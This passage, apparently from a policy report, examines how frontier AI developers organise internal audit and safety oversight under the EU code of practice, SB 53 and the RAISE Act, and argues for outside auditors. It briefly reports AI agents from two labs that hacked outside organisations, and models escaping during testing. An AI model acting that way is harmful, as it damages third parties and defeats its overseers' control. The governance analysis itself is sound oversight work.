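**What to audit.** Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems that guard and monitor it, or how the company makes decisions about it. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheap and, according to Gomez and colleagues, stay valid longer because authority within a company seldom changes. That assumption does not fit OpenAI or Google, which have repeatedly reorganised their safety staff. Such audits can also miss what happens in practice. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left a known software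 flaw unrepaired, which hackers used to break in.

Only an audit of decision-making directly examines the conduct of senior leaders. A chief executive who wanted to avoid that scrutiny could keep the audit team busy testing models. The usual professional rules make this harder because they require the head of audit to propose the audit plan and the board to approve it.

**Who does the work.** A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two.

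| Staffing | Main advantage | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company and its secrets stay inside | The company controls their careers, and recruits from the safety team may end up auditing their own work |
| In-house head with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with rare skills | The company can choose not to invite a critical specialist back |
| Outside firm | Quick to set up, with established methods | The firm may want to keep the contract or sell other services |

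Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists, because the head can see the most sensitive material and share only what the specialists need. A company can also change its approach as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, used an outside firm in 2018, later combined outside and in-house auditors, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. An AI developer that recruited auditors from its safety team would need to have them wait before reviewing anything they had helped design.

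Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, about three models will come out between audits. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from their own work, so Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing more often only in areas that change fast or have recently failed. Auditors can also complete an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks. Such reviews make auditors more independent only if they or the board can start one without asking the managers concerned.

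Software can check some controls continuously, which gives managers less opportunity to get them in order just before an audit. But if the company's engineers build and maintain the software, the auditors depend on those engineers for what it records, and someone has to audit the software too.

Auditors may see organisation charts and board minutes, which show how a company intends to make decisions. Written procedures give more detail, and interviews and incident records show whether staff follow them. The most sensitive material includes system logs, test results and the model's weights, the numbers a thief could use to run a copy of it. Auditors who see only policies and procedures can confirm that a company has good rules, but not that staff follow them. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

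AI developers have good reasons to protect their secrets, but a manager could cite those reasons to refuse an awkward request. Developers can limit the risk to their secrets without refusing access. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the internal reasoning of two of its models for a fixed time and at a limited rate. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state openly that they offer only limited assurance when they cannot see enough. It would also help if the board settled disputes over access, rather than the managers under review.

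### What Commitment 8 requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Commitment 8 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers how a company organises and supports the people who manage these risks.

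It requires companies to assign four responsibilities, which closely follow the three lines model. A company is presumed to have done this properly if it makes the following arrangements:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work.
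- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

The executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities", such as research and product development. Mia Glaese became OpenAI's Vice President of Research and Safety in July 2026, and Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither could easily fill the monitoring role under this condition. Their companies may have given the role to someone else, or may satisfy the code in another way, because the code's list describes one safe way to comply and does not rule out others.

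The code requires directors to monitor whether the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is useful because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly ran short of it. But the code sets no minimum, and executives do not have to show directors how much the safety team asked for. US budget rules require similar disclosure of inspectors general's requests.

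The duty to provide assurance to the board is also flexible. Companies must arrange for it, but the code lists internal audit among the possible providers only "if available", so a developer could give the task to a board subcommittee or someone else.

The code covers incentives and retaliation under a general duty to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include "affording sufficient independence of staff involved in systemic risk assessment", giving those staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and not dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing people who disclose systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe are real. Because these are examples and not separate duties, a regulator would find it hard to penalise a company just for tying a safety head's bonus to launches. The code has no rule on how long a safety head should serve or who may dismiss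 them.

Its reporting rules may do more to expose a weak safety function. Companies must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which includes how they divide responsibility for risk. Their report on each model must explain how they decided to go ahead with it. An official could therefore notice if the same executive was responsible for both building a model and monitoring its risks.

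### Who signed and how the EU enforces it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are also not on the Commission's list. The AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in Europe whether or not they sign, but non-signatories have to show compliance in some other way.

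The European Commission has said that, for companies that signed the code, it will focus on whether they follow it. Bertuzzi reported that these companies could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

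The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most capable models received extra questions. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for one because they thought existing legal protection was inadequate.

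The rules then had their first serious test when the Commission began looking into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported this and noted doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. By late November, the Commission had not penalised either company but had asked both for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

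The Commission also has few people to check the answers. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit. An open letter summarised by Uuk complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

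### Has any developer set up internal audit for AI safety?

In the 2024 revision of his paper, Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have undisclosed arrangements. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found plenty of security certificates and outside tests of particular models, but little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies as a whole followed their safety frameworks.

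Microsoft placed the safety framework it published in February 2025 under its normal corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit. There is no public account of what the auditors have examined or whether they have challenged a release. Five of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received at least some credit for internal audit, so other developers have mentioned something similar.

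Anthropic has a team whose job is to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail, and in 2025 it reviewed an internal risk report. The team does some of what Schuett wants from auditors. But it is a research team, and there is no public evidence that the board appoints its head or sets its budget.

No developer has publicly described an internal audit team that regularly examines AI safety and reports to the board. A stock exchange listing may not change this. The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to have internal audit, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not. An audit team set up to check a company's accounts may also never look at safety tests. The AI Office may know more, because it receives the unredacted frameworks.

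### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry it out. They must follow the framework, and if they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Each company chooses its own governance practices. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

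The law is stronger on retaliation. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues who have the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

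Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and must update them every month on the investigation. They must tell directors and officers about these reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. Safety staff can therefore reach the board without depending on their manager's goodwill.

The dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 show the limits of this protection. Tomek Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, telling it something would not in itself count as a protected report. If the researchers had also raised the danger with managers, they could argue that they were really dismissed for that, and OpenAI might then have to prove otherwise.

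Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York will have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

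| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Four responsibilities, with oversight by a board committee or similar body | The company describes its own practices | Similar to California |
| Resources for safety staff | "Appropriate", under directors' oversight | No rule | No rule |
| Internal audit | Optional | No rule | No rule |
| Retaliation | Avoiding it is an example of good culture | Banned for certain staff and reports | Left to general state law |
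| Tenure and dismissal of safety heads | No rule | No rule, apart from retaliation | No rule |
| Pay of safety heads | Sound incentives are an example of good culture | No rule | No rule |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Both state laws still allow most of the ways a leader could weaken a safety team. A developer could replace the team's head every year, tie the next head's pay to launch dates, cut the team's computing power, or split the team among product groups. None of this would violate SB 53 unless it punished someone for a protected report or contradicted the company's own framework. The fines are also small for a company like Anthropic, which at its third-quarter rate earns $1 million in less than ten minutes.

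### The case for outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author Miles Brundage once headed OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gives several reasons to have outside experts check a developer's safety claims and practices. Outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions, do not gain from an early launch, and can carry lessons from one developer to another. Government institutes in Britain and the US have already tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

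The paper defines four levels of assurance, which describe how much an audit proves. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they examine the whole company and need more access to its secrets. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

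Critics of this approach reply that outside auditors can be under the same pressure as inside ones. An auditor chosen and paid by a developer may lose the next contract if its report is harsh, and even an unpaid auditor needs the developer's permission to get access. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts much of this. It reports that outsiders now usually work under private contracts, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers. It also recommends that a non-profit body supervise auditors under government-approved standards, and calls for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

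There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say which contributed most. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, although random assignment would make less difference with only a handful of qualified auditors.

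A central fund would not solve the problem of access. The EU's code helps a little. Companies that sign it must publish their criteria for choosing outside evaluators to study models already on the market, may not retaliate against those evaluators for their findings, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the company still decides who meets its criteria. The AI Act gives the Commission a right to examine models without the company's permission, but its small staff limits how often it can use that right.
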